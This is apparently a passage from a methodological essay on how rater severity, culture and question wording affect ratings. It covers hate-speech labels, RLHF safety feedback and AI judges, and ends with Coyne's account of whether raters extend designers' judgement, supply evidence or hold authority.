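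| Explanation | Level in Irish texts | Irish severity | Level in Israeli texts | Israeli severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the texts differ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Only the raters differ | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both differ | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Adding the same number to the true values of a pool's texts and to the severity of its raters leaves every expected score unchanged. A thousand more articles would make the averages more precise, but neither they nor a more sophisticated model would help decide among the three explanations. If both groups rated the same speech, and the Irish raters gave it a 3 and the Israeli raters a 4, the Irish raters would be one point stricter, which would single out the third explanation. But with only one speech, any random error in its ratings would affect the whole comparison.

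V-Dem links the ratings of experts on different countries in three ways. About 12% of its experts, called bridge coders, have also rated another country over a long period. About 350 experts have rated several countries at a single date. Since its 2015–16 survey, V-Dem has also used vignettes about imaginary countries, which experts can rate whatever country they know. After each update, its team checks whether experts put the vignettes in a consistent order. In 2018, the team replaced about a fifth of the vignettes.

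Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that even this much bridge coding doesn't fully solve the problem. When Pemstein and colleagues tried a standard version of the model, it pulled poorly linked countries toward the middle of the scale. The Netherlands' score for freedom from political killings, for example, fell in 2013–14, the only period in which every expert agreed that there were no such killings.

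V-Dem now starts from the average of the experts' raw ratings, weighted by their stated confidence, and adjusts it where the links show that standards differ. This gives more sensible scores for countries like the Netherlands. But for a poorly linked country, the published score stays close to the raw average, so differences in its experts' standards may go uncorrected.

Shared cases revealed one such difference in V-Dem's ratings. Its historians rate countries before 1900, plus a couple of later decades, usually 1900 to 1920, that its other experts also cover. Many historians gave the same years higher scores than the other experts did. Pemstein and colleagues think the historians had lower standards because they were used to the less democratic governments of the nineteenth century. Without the overlap, some countries might have seemed to become less democratic around 1900 just because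 a different expert took over.

Experts who rate several countries can link those countries' scales only if they apply the same standard to each. Some experts who rated other countries at a single date rated them quite differently from the countries' regular experts, which caused sudden jumps in the scores. V-Dem therefore uses these single-date ratings to compare experts' standards but no longer counts them directly toward a country's score. Pemstein and colleagues concede that counting them directly should in principle make the estimates more accurate.

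The researchers also say that the model largely assumes away systematic errors other than differences in thresholds. An expert may use one set of thresholds for their own country and another for foreign countries, and the researchers are considering how to allow for this. If Irish raters were stricter with Israeli articles than with Irish ones, having them rate some Israeli articles would link the two pools but give the wrong correction.

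### The many-facet Rasch model

Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, come from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on ability and on how hard the question is. The many-facet version adds the strictness of the examiner. For text n, question i, rater j and answer category k, it is

log[P(n, i, j, k) / P(n, i, j, k−1)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k)

The left side is the log-odds that the rater chooses category k over the one just below it. The log-odds rise with the level of the text, θ, and fall with the difficulty of the question, δ, the severity of the rater, α, and the threshold for the category, τ. A question about genocide is more "difficult" than one about insults because a post must be more hateful before raters say the question applies to it.

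Suppose that a post's level is 1 and that the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A rater with a severity of 0 has log-odds of 1, and so picks the higher of two neighbouring categories 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 has log-odds of 0, and so picks it 50% of the time. Because the model accounts for this difference in severity, it can use both raters' answers to estimate the post's level even when they disagree.

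V-Dem's model is more flexible than the Rasch model because it gives each expert their own thresholds and reliability. The Rasch model summarises each rater in one number, so it would fit badly for someone who avoids both ends of the scale, like the group with the weak loading in the proverb example. Researchers who use Rasch models treat a bad fit as a warning about the rater or the question and don't add parameters to accommodate it.

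In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied the model to 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, labelled by 11,143 online workers in the United States. The workers answered ten questions about each comment rather than giving it a single yes-or-no label. The questions included whether the comment was respectful, insulting or dehumanising and whether it called for violence or genocide. The model combined the answers into one score, running from supportive speech to calls for genocide.

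Each worker rated only 26 comments, so two random workers would seldom have many in common. The team therefore included six comments from a shared reference set in every batch and spread the other 20 so that different workers' batches overlapped. Even workers who had rated none of the same comments were linked through other workers, so the model could estimate everyone's severity on one scale. A typical comment had only about four raters, and if all four were strict, it would have looked mild without a correction for severity.

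Kennedy and colleagues conclude, unusually, that a low kappa isn't necessarily a fault, because raters with different severities ought to give different answers. They want each rater to be consistent.

The model separated the comments with a reliability of 94%. The scores are therefore precise, but they may not match what the writers meant or what people in another country would think. All the workers were in the United States, so the corrections remove differences in severity only among US workers. The team also used measures of fit to remove workers who seemed to have given poor labels. This should catch people who click at random, but it could also exclude someone who understood certain comments in an unusual but correct way.

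### Severity that changes with the subject

One number per rater can't show differential rater functioning. A rater who is half a point too strict about posts that attack Muslims and half a point too lenient about posts that attack women will have an estimated severity of about zero after seeing equal numbers of both. To detect this, researchers add an interaction between the rater and the group, m, that a post is about:

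log[P(n, i, j, k, m) / P(n, i, j, k−1, m)] = θ(n) − δ(i) − α(j) − τ(k) − β(j, m)

β is the extra severity of rater j toward texts about group m, and it is zero for every group if the rater has one standard for all of them. In the earlier example, a β of 0.5 would lower the chance of choosing the higher category from 73% to 62%, but only for posts about that group.

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, looked for such effects in the same American dataset. Raters tended to see more hate in comments targeting their own racial group than other raters did, even after the model adjusted for how hateful the comments were.

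Suvarna and colleagues found this pattern for posts about Asians but the reverse for posts about Black people. The two studies may not conflict, because Suvarna and colleagues asked about the toxicity of machine-written posts, while Sachdeva and colleagues asked ten questions about real comments.

Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" because they think hate speech often has no agreed correct label. Avoiding it is sensible even if they are wrong about that, because an interaction shows that a rater or group departs from the common scale but doesn't show who is right.

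### Human and AI raters on one scale

*Rating the Raters*, published in August 2026, adds language models to this comparison. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values they had estimated from the human ratings. They then had nine models rate 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human ratings, and estimated how severe each model was on the human scale.

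All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they labelled comments as hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest, at −0.18, and GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76. This gap of 0.58 means GPT-OSS had about 1.8 times GPT-5.4's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, so newer models may be closer to people.

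Severity also depended on the question. The models were especially ready to call a comment hate speech but reluctant to say that it dehumanised anyone or called for genocide. One comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, and 65.2% of human raters called it dehumanising, but only two of the nine models did. The researchers suggest that models take the severe questions more literally and apply the hate speech label more broadly.

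A ranking of the comments would have hidden much of this, because when the researchers built a separate scale from the models' ratings of 5,990 comments, its order correlated with the human one at 0.916. Agreement between the models would also have been misleading. Their alpha on the question about violence was 0.758, but the thresholds for that question were out of order, so the five answers didn't work as five increasing steps.

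Question order also mattered. With the genocide question first instead of last, GPT-OSS became more severe, and its odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half. This shift is about as large as the original gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4, so part of a model's apparent severity may come from the order of the questions.

The researchers then tested the nine models for differential rater functioning on the larger set of comments. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 had a statistically significant interaction. Every model labelled comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than its general severity predicted, while most labelled comments about gay people as hateful less readily than predicted.

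The common scale comes from raters in the United States, so these interactions measure departures from American judgements. The models may overrate the hostility in comments about Muslims, or the American raters may have missed some of it. If Muslim raters had supplied the scale, the same model ratings might have shown no interaction. The study is also limited because most of the comments were in English and each model rated each comment only once.

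### What no correction can restore

All these methods adjust scores that raters have already given, so they can't recover a distinction the raters never made. Suppose a rater who never thinks of gratitude scores ten arguments about ageing parents, five of which rest on it. The rater gives all ten the lowest score for gratitude. Correcting for severity would raise all ten scores equally, without showing which five should be higher. V-Dem's model would give this rater's scores almost no weight and use the other raters' scores instead, which works only if some of those raters noticed the gratitude.

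The correction can even make scores less accurate if most raters share a misreading. If four American raters read the five arguments as conformity and one Chinese rater doesn't, the Chinese rater will seem to make larger errors. A model that weights raters by their apparent reliability will then give the one correct reading less influence, and its score will look more certain than if the Americans had disagreed.

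Researchers could detect the problem by using anchor texts whose authors had said which values they meant, much as the eye chart was used in the survey of eyesight. If the correction didn't move the scores closer to the authors' answers, researchers could stop using it.

Corrections also cannot produce a score for a value that is missing from the list. The list Kiesel and colleagues used, for example, did not include gratitude.

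## Feedback data used to train and test chatbots

Developers can correct for a rater's severity, or compare insiders with outsiders, only if they know who judged which answers. Few safety datasets record enough about their raters for this. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 candidate datasets and found eight that include both where the raters come from and demographic details such as their age and gender.

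### Who the raters are

According to Saakyan and colleagues, most of the human feedback used in RLHF and safety training has come from geographically homogeneous pools of raters. They cite three papers that Anthropic and DeepMind published in 2022 but don't say how many raters came from each country, so it is hard to know how narrow these pools were. OpenAI initially rejected rater candidates who often disagreed with its researchers, which would have narrowed its pool regardless of the raters' nationalities.

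A more recent dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a much wider range of raters, with more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the raters for general, scientific and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for multilingual questions.

Recruiting raters from many countries doesn't guarantee that insiders influence the result. Three to five raters compared each pair of answers, and the team kept the three judgements that agreed most closely. Suppose three Americans and two Chinese raters compare two answers to a question about Mei. The Americans slightly prefer the answer that tells her to stay in Toronto, while the Chinese raters strongly prefer the other. The team would keep the three American judgements and discard both Chinese ones.

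The team also dropped every comparison in which at least one rater thought neither answer was valid. If a Chinese rater rejected both answers as insulting, the team would drop the example, and the model would learn nothing from the objection.

### How much of the difference between raters follows culture

Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into the cultural zones of a map that Inglehart and Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression. A zone can span continents, and the one called Latin America includes both Guatemala and the Philippines. Where a dataset offered a choice, the researchers used the country where a rater was born or had lived longest rather than nationality, because online workers with two passports may report whichever nationality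 gets them better pay.

They then modelled each rating as

H(i, j) = β + u(i) + v(j) + ε(i, j)

where H(i, j) is the rating that rater i gives item j, β is the overall average, u(i) is the rater's severity, v(j) is the level of the item and ε is random error. In a second model they added a constant for each cultural zone and checked how much less u varied between raters. If zones explained all the differences in severity, this variance would fall to zero.

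Three of the eight datasets are D3CODE, CREHate and CulturalFrames. In PRISM, about 1,300 people from many countries rated their own conversations with chatbots. In DIVE, 636 people judged the safety of 1,000 generated images. In DICES-990, people in the United States and India rated chatbot conversations. NLPositionality contains possible hate speech, and in the last dataset, people judged how serious various harmful topics are. The table shows the percentage by which the variance of u fell when the researchers accounted for each factor.

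| Dataset | Age, gender and (where recorded) ethnicity | Cultural zone | Zone, after allowing for age, gender and ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CulturalFrames* | 4.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 |
| DICES-990 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| *D3CODE* | 0.8 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Harmful topics | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| DIVE | 8.9 | 2.6 | none |
| NLPositionality | 10.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| PRISM | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| CREHate | 5.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

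On average, zone explained about 5% of the differences in severity, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity together. The other 95% was between people in the same zone. In *D3CODE*, differences between people, countries and regions made up about 43% of all the variation in scores, so the zones' 5.2% comes to about 2% of the total.

The 5% average would drop to 3.2% without *CulturalFrames*. That study has a nested design, so its zones may differ because their raters saw different images. PRISM has a similar problem, since each conversation has only one rater and people in different zones may have asked chatbots about different things. In DIVE, all the raters lived in Britain or the United States. Their country of birth probably overlapped heavily with their ethnicity, which would explain why zone added nothing once the model accounted for demographics.

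But the model could also understate the effect of culture, because it gives each zone a single constant. If a zone's raters were stricter about some topics and more lenient about others, those differences could cancel out, and zone would seem to have no effect. A constant shift cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers, so the study mainly measures the kind of difference that matters least in RLHF.

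### Items that only one group calls unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that only one quadrant's raters would consider unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met this definition. One was a comment asking how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expression countries objected to it, but none of the eight from secular, self-expression countries did. A developer who used only raters from the second group would have passed it as safe.

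The evidence behind the 10% is often thin. A quadrant needs only three raters, and the method starts by treating every possible rate of objection as equally likely. If two of the three object, the probability that most people in the quadrant would object is 0.69. That exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the item counts if the other quadrants clearly see no problem, but one changed vote would remove it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the share of such items to about 3%.

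Three people from the same country will often split two to one by chance. Comparing the results with those from randomly formed groups, as the five-country study of hate speech did, would show how many of these items reflect culture.

A difference in severity could also produce such items. In DICES-990, 107 conversations drew objections only from raters in the traditional, survival quadrant, and 23 only from those in the secular, self-expression quadrant. The first group may have ranked the conversations in much the same order as the second but had a lower threshold for "unsafe". In that case, a developer could catch most of the 107 by lowering the threshold for everyone, without recruiting new raters. The first group's lower threshold can't explain the 23 conversations that only the second group objected to.

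### Chatbot replies relabelled in Nigeria and India

Raters' reasons can help show whether they misunderstood a text or applied a different threshold. For *DIASAFETY-CC*, Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar (2025) had three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabel 1,095 short English exchanges between a user and a chatbot and explain each choice. The six volunteers' combined labels matched the original ones, which the researchers attribute to Western raters, for only 55% of the exchanges.

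Nearly all the disagreement was over exchanges originally labeled safe. The volunteers labeled about 80% of these unsafe, and they agreed with about 97% of the original unsafe labels. The rule for combining their votes contributed to this, because three unsafe votes out of six were enough to label an exchange unsafe.

The comparison is also only partly between cultures, because classifiers supplied the original labels for two of the five categories, which together contain half of the exchanges. One of these two categories, advice that only a professional should give, had the highest rate of disagreement. The volunteers didn't agree closely among themselves either, with a kappa of 0.42 in India and 0.19 in Nigeria.

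In one exchange, the user asks who is biologically human but doesn't deserve the right to life, and the chatbot replies that pregnant women don't, according to opponents of abortion. The original label was "safe", but all six volunteers chose "unsafe". Ajayi and colleagues say that the volunteers missed the sarcasm. But one Nigerian volunteer wrote that the chatbot's sarcastic response could upset people, so at least that volunteer recognised the sarcasm and still objected.

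Other volunteers complained that the chatbot hadn't challenged the user's hostile question. They seem to have expected a safe chatbot to correct a prejudiced user, while the original raters may have judged only whether the reply itself was offensive. If so, clearer instructions might have removed much of the disagreement.

### Consistent answers to different questions

The different meanings of "helpful" raise the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss them in arguing more broadly that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. Some raters answer without having an opinion, while others form one on the spot and might form a different one if the wording changed.

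To see how often this happens, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate prompts for harm from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In 16.7% of pairs of equivalent PluriHarms prompts, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

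Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about half that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full gap as the effect of removing raters.

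Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive. The scale may explain part of this link, because a rater who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while one who scores near the middle can vary in either direction. Removing the same number of raters at random would also change some close votes.

This filter probably doesn't remove one social group more than another, since demographic and ideological differences explained little of the inconsistency. But it can't detect a failure of measurement invariance, and the measurement equation shows why. Suppose a rater from group g scores the same answer twice. The difference between the two scores is

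y₁ − y₂ = [ν(g) + λ(g)η + ε₁] − [ν(g) + λ(g)η + ε₂] = ε₁ − ε₂

The intercept, the loading and η (whichever quality the rater takes "helpful" to mean) are the same on both occasions, so they cancel. Only the random error remains, so a group with an unusual intercept, loading or understanding of the word would pass the check as easily as any other group.

In an invented example, 60 raters take "helpful" to mean informative and 40 take it to mean supportive. When asked which of two answers is more helpful, the 60 choose a detailed one and the 40 choose a kind one, and each rater makes the same choice again a month later. A reward model would learn that the detailed answer wins 60% of the time, as if the raters disagreed about which answer they wanted. If the developers had asked which answer was more informative and then which was more supportive, all 100 raters would have agreed on each question.

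If raters understand a question the same way but disagree because they want different things, developers might train models that adapt to different users. If they disagree because they understand the question differently, developers should improve it. To find the cause, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing for differential item functioning, comparing the structure of answers across groups, or interviewing raters about how they understood the criteria. Re3Culture collects some of this information from the start, because its participants rank the values behind their answers.

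### How closely native raters agree

One alternative is to use raters from the culture concerned. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, recruited two native speakers for each of ten countries to help choose test cases about cultural sensitivity. In one kind of case, a chatbot fails if it helps with a request without accounting for a local taboo, such as giving someone in France chrysanthemums, which signify death there. The raters, who had all lived in their country for at least 15 years, scored from 1 to 5 how strongly people there would react if someone broke each norm.

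Their agreement was moderate, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50. This version of kappa penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. An outsider who reached 0.50 with one of these raters would agree with that rater about as well as a second insider did.

The agreement figure might have been higher for a more varied set of norms. AI models had already selected the candidate norms for being sensitive, and raters have few easy cases to agree on when most items deserve a 4 or a 5.

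Native speakers agreed far more closely in *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot answers. The study collected 3,490 questions, mostly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and had native speakers score answers from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. When other native speakers rescored a sample, agreement (alpha) was 0.84 for Chinese, 0.86 for Arab and 0.92 for Japanese speakers.

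The task was probably easier because most of the answers came from nine language models of very different quality, and many of the questions had factual answers. Two Chinese raters can easily agree that a model has explained a proverb wrongly, but they might still disagree about how many people would mind receiving an unlucky gift.

Insiders also don't know everything about their own culture. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers which questions they could answer without looking anything up. They could answer 87% to 100% of the questions about social norms and everyday knowledge, depending on the culture. For questions about language, proverbs and slang, they could answer 56% in Chinese, 23% in Japanese and 20% in Arabic.

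### Training models on native speakers' feedback

Guo and colleagues paired the best and worst answers to each question and trained four small models from 2024 to prefer the better one. GPT-4o then used human reference answers to score the models' answers to new questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers. The table shows the average scores before and after training.

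| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every score rose, although Mistral's barely did. Guo and colleagues think a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before this kind of training can help much.

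These gains don't show that insiders give better feedback than outsiders, because the training data also differed from other datasets in its questions. Guo and colleagues list *HelpSteer3-Preference* among the few other collections of native feedback in several languages, but training on its Chinese comparisons lowered the Chinese scores of three of the four models, including Gemma's, which fell from 6.49 to 6.13. If both datasets had native raters, the raters' culture can't explain why one helped and the other didn't. A more likely explanation is that the questions in *HelpSteer3-Preference* were general, while those in the other dataset were about culture, like the test's.

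Guo and colleagues also compared training on questions about the raters' own culture with training on questions about foreign cultures. Llama scored higher with questions about the home culture (4.87 against 4.69 in Chinese, and 3.50 against 2.98 in Arabic), and higher still with a mixture of both. But native speakers rated both sets of answers, so this experiment doesn't compare insiders with outsiders either.

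A direct test would have insiders and outsiders compare the same answers to the same questions, then train one copy of a model on each group's choices. None of the chatbot studies described so far did this. In the closest experiments, Suvarna and colleagues trained classifiers to detect toxicity, and Joshi and colleagues trained them to detect sarcasm. Both found that classifiers did slightly worse when trained on outsiders' labels than on insiders', but the differences could be due to chance. Recognising toxicity or sarcasm is a narrower task than giving advice, so we can't tell from these results whether a chatbot trained by outsiders would advise Mei differently.

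### AI judges as one more outside pool

Many developers now use a language model as the rater, as Guo and colleagues did for their test. Researchers can compare the model's ratings with those of insiders, just as they would with foreign raters.

In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user from one of ten places in East and Southeast Asia asks a chatbot for practical help, such as arranging a wedding tea ceremony in a hotel. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on six measures, including helpfulness, harmlessness and plausibility. To check its scores, 42 raters matched to these places scored 1,250 of the conversations, and each conversation received three ratings.

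GPT-5 mini came within one point of the insiders' average 90.1% of the time, while two insiders came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Its average distance from the insiders was also smaller, at 0.581 points against 0.727. But the average of three people is a steadier target than one person's score. If the judge's errors were as large as a single insider's, and all the errors were independent and roughly normally distributed, its expected distance from the average would be

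0.727 × √[(1 + 1/3) / (1 + 1)] ≈ 0.594

So overall, the judge did about as well as one more insider would have. The next table shows the results for each region with the same adjustment. A negative bias means the judge gave lower scores than the insiders.

| Region | Insiders within one point of each other | Judge within one point of insiders' average | Distance expected of another insider | Judge's distance | Judge's bias |
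|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 92.7% | 90.6% | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| China | 81.5% | 88.8% | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.30 |
| South Korea | 91.2% | 90.1% | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.29 |
| Thailand | 85.8% | 92.1% | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.21 |
| Philippines | 81.0% | 93.4% | 0.71 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| Indonesia | 93.0% | 93.2% | 0.59 | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Singapore | 83.8% | 85.7% | 0.66 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Brunei | 91.3% | 90.2% | 0.56 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
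| Malaysia | 86.9% | 89.4% | 0.63 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Japan | 89.7% | 91.3% | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.09 |

Vietnamese raters had the smallest average distance from each other, but the judge was much further from them than another Vietnamese rater would have been. In the Philippines, where raters were furthest apart, the judge was closer to them than another Filipino rater would have been.

The biases in Vietnam and Japan differ by more than half a point. The judge may have been harsher toward Vietnamese conversations, which would be differential rater functioning. But each panel of insiders scored only its own region's conversations, so the Vietnamese panel may instead have been generous. If the judge is responsible, comparisons between regions could be badly wrong. The widest gap Tan and colleagues report between social groups in the quality of GPT-5 mini's help is only 0.165 points.

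Across all regions and measures, the judge gave scores 0.126 points lower than the insiders did, which Tan and colleagues see as some protection against inflated scores. But it rated harmlessness, which includes avoiding taboos, 0.168 points higher than the insiders did, and leniency is most worrying on this measure.

The judge also had advantages that an ordinary outsider wouldn't. Along with each conversation, it received a list of taboos and criteria for success. GPT-5 mini had written these lists and had also played both the user and the chatbot in the conversations that the insiders scored.

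A judge that relies on a list of taboos can also make mistakes. In one conversation, a Christian user in Malaysian Borneo wants to repay a neighbour who brought tuak, a local rice wine, to a dinner. The chatbot suggests giving a jar of tuak in return. The judge gave this advice the lowest score for harmlessness because its list included serving alcohol to Muslim guests. But the neighbour had brought tuak to the dinner, so someone from the area might well see nothing wrong with the gift.

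Other models made poorer judges. Tan and colleagues tried eleven, and all were stricter on average than the insiders. GPT-5.4 mini came within one point 65.6% of the time, while Grok 4.20, which had a bias of −1.10, did so only 45.0% of the time. Developers could correct for the strictness, which explains some of the error, but good results from one AI judge don't justify using a different one.

AI models have also had trouble predicting how particular groups of people would rate something. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether four fairly small models could predict if raters from each quadrant of the cultural map would find an item unsafe. On *D3CODE*, none consistently beat a program that always answers "unsafe". They were somewhat better at finding items that would divide the quadrants, which developers could then send to human raters. The best model had an F1 of 0.72, but half the items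 were divisive, so answering yes every time would have scored about 0.67.

It is also hard to tell whose judgements an AI model shares. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o agrees mostly with the original, Western labels. Its yes-or-no labels had a correlation of 0.43 with the original labels, 0.42 with the Nigerian volunteers' and 0.34 with the Indian volunteers'. But the difference between the first two is negligible, and classifiers had produced half of the original labels.

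Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 27,860 conversations to which their judge, GPT-5 mini, had given perfect scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The same judge's average score for the model on these measures rose from 3.03 to 3.10 in English and from 2.46 to 2.55 in the users' own languages. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, native speakers' feedback raised the same model's scores by more, even allowing for their longer scale. But the two teams used different questions and training methods, so we can't attribute the larger gain to the human raters.

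## Whether accurate raters are also entitled to decide

Even if American raters understood Chinese users' questions as well as Chinese raters do, a developer would still need a reason to let the American raters choose the answers Chinese users get.

Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear what role raters' judgements are meant to play, and describes three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about some fact. Or they may have authority, as representatives of a population, to decide how a system should behave.

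These roles require different things of raters, even on the same task. For example, a woman in China might tell a chatbot that her father has had a stroke and that she is his only child but works in another city. She asks whether to place him in a care home. Raters in Ohio who have never lived in China then score the chatbot's advice.

### Extending the designers' judgement

Under the extension model, raters try to answer as the designers would. Designers therefore choose people who tend to agree with them, ask which answer best fits company policy, and check the results against labels they wrote themselves. They can treat disagreement between raters as noise, settle it by majority vote, and may overrule any label they still think is wrong. OpenAI's researchers worked roughly this way on InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered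 raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The raters in Ohio could do this job well. Suppose the rule requires an answer to mention at least one alternative to a care home, discuss the cost and leave the decision to the user. Raters only have to apply the rule consistently, and the designers can check this by labelling a sample of the answers themselves. The sample should include answers to questions from both countries, in case raters apply the rule more strictly when the family is foreign.

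A vaguer rule, such as "respect the user's family values", would require raters to work out what those values are, and their consistency would no longer show that they are right.

Extension also makes entitlement a question about the company rather than the raters, who need no standing of their own. One can still ask why a firm in California should decide how a chatbot advises Chinese families. Coyne offers two considerations in the firm's favour: companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to people, and keeping the decision with them makes it clear who is responsible for any harm.

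### Supplying evidence

Raters can supply evidence about facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, or about what a community believes. For the first kind of evidence, Coyne recommends choosing knowledgeable raters and asking what they think is true. Agreement among them is a reasonable check because they are all trying to find the same answer, and developers can usually take a majority vote.

Advice about care homes depends on many such facts. In *Caring alone*, Xiang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out that Chinese law makes adult children responsible for their parents' care. In the 495 Zhihu posts they studied, only children and their spouses reported monthly pensions of 100 to 200 yuan for parents in farming families and 7,000 to 10,000 yuan for retired civil servants. Paying for a care home out of the father's pension could be good advice for one family and useless to another.

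Outsiders can look up pensions and laws. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), raters read source documents about each question before judging the answers. They agreed 72% of the time on whether an answer was culturally appropriate and 81% on whether another was factually wrong. These are raw agreement rates, so they don't show that the reading made anyone accurate.

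Other facts are easier to miss. According to *Research on the requirement characteristics and differentiated service design*, a study of care services in China, people are more likely to judge a child unfilial for not looking after a parent if the child lives near or with the parent, or has no siblings. A rater in Ohio might treat "I am his only child" as background, though it could be why the woman is asking.

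A majority vote helps only if raters are right more often than they are wrong. If each rater is right 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently, a majority of five will be right about 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85% of the time. But if a false assumption lowers each rater's accuracy to 40%, hiring more outsiders would make the results worse, because a majority of five will be right about 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only about 15%.

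When the question is what a community believes, Coyne instead advises developers to choose raters who represent the community or are good at sensing its opinions, and to ask them whether people there would object. Developers should record the share of raters on each side rather than insist on agreement, because a majority vote would erase the differences they want to measure.

*Adaptations to the One-Child Policy* (Chen, Zhuoga and Deng, 2021) shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. In its survey of 473 young urban workers in China, 69% disagreed that sending parents to a nursing home goes against filial piety. Yet 51% said they definitely wouldn't consider it for their own parents, and another 20% said they probably wouldn't. A rater who predicts that young Chinese people accept nursing homes could be right about the principle and wrong about what they would do. Re3Culture's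 separate questions about community expectations and personal views would help distinguish the two.

Small panels are also risky, since three people drawn at random from this survey's sample would have about a one in three chance of including nobody who thought nursing homes violated filial piety. The answers date from 2007 and come from the children's generation. Parents may see things differently. *Negotiating filial care in transitions*, an ethnography of Chinese nursing homes, cites a 2014 survey in which only 3.73% of older people chose institutional care.

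A developer who wanted to use the Ohio raters as evidence would have to compare their predictions with the results of a good survey, and their factual judgements with checked answers. The woman's own wishes are also a matter of fact. She may want practical help, or reassurance that a care home isn't a betrayal. Researchers could ask people who send such questions what they wanted, and use the replies as first-party labels.

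### Holding authority

Raters' judgments can be evidence, giving a developer reason to believe, for example, that an answer would offend people. If the raters have authority, the developer has a reason to act on their judgments whether or not the raters have found a correct answer. Coyne doesn't think a single rater has this authority. A group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions, much as a government is bound by its legislature.

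Developers would ask such a group directly whether the system should be able to produce a given answer. Testing members against the designers' labels would defeat the purpose, and so would removing those who disagree with the rest. How to combine the members' views is then a question of fairness. Majority rule is the usual starting point, especially if people who lose one vote can win others, but a minority that always loses may have a claim to extra weight.

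One such decision is whether a chatbot should encourage adult children to care for their parents at home or present a care home as an ordinary option. People could know exactly what everyone in China thinks and still disagree about this. However well the raters in Ohio understand the question, they are not entitled to settle it.

Passing an invariance test would not entitle American raters to decide the scores. Suppose they gave every answer the same score as a representative Chinese panel. The two groups would pass any invariance test, and the developer could use the American scores to predict the panel's. But if the panel later changed its mind, the developer would have to use its new scores instead of the old American ones.

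Belonging to a culture doesn't entitle raters to decide for it either, since six Chinese online workers don't represent China. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset with samples of raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Balancing makes the samples more representative, but it doesn't oblige developers to follow the ratings. A panel on care homes would also need people old enough to live in one. Such a panel might reasonably set the chatbot's default advice, but it would have a weaker claim to decide what the chatbot tells one woman about her own father.

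### Choosing a role for each question

Coyne chooses between the models by first asking what would make a judgement correct. Raters should supply evidence about facts when the answer doesn't depend on opinion, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, and evidence about a community's standards when the answer depends on those, such as whether a word is offensive. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, the choice is between extension and authority. A company's interest in its own style favours extension, and the need for democratic legitimacy favours authority when a decision affects many people.

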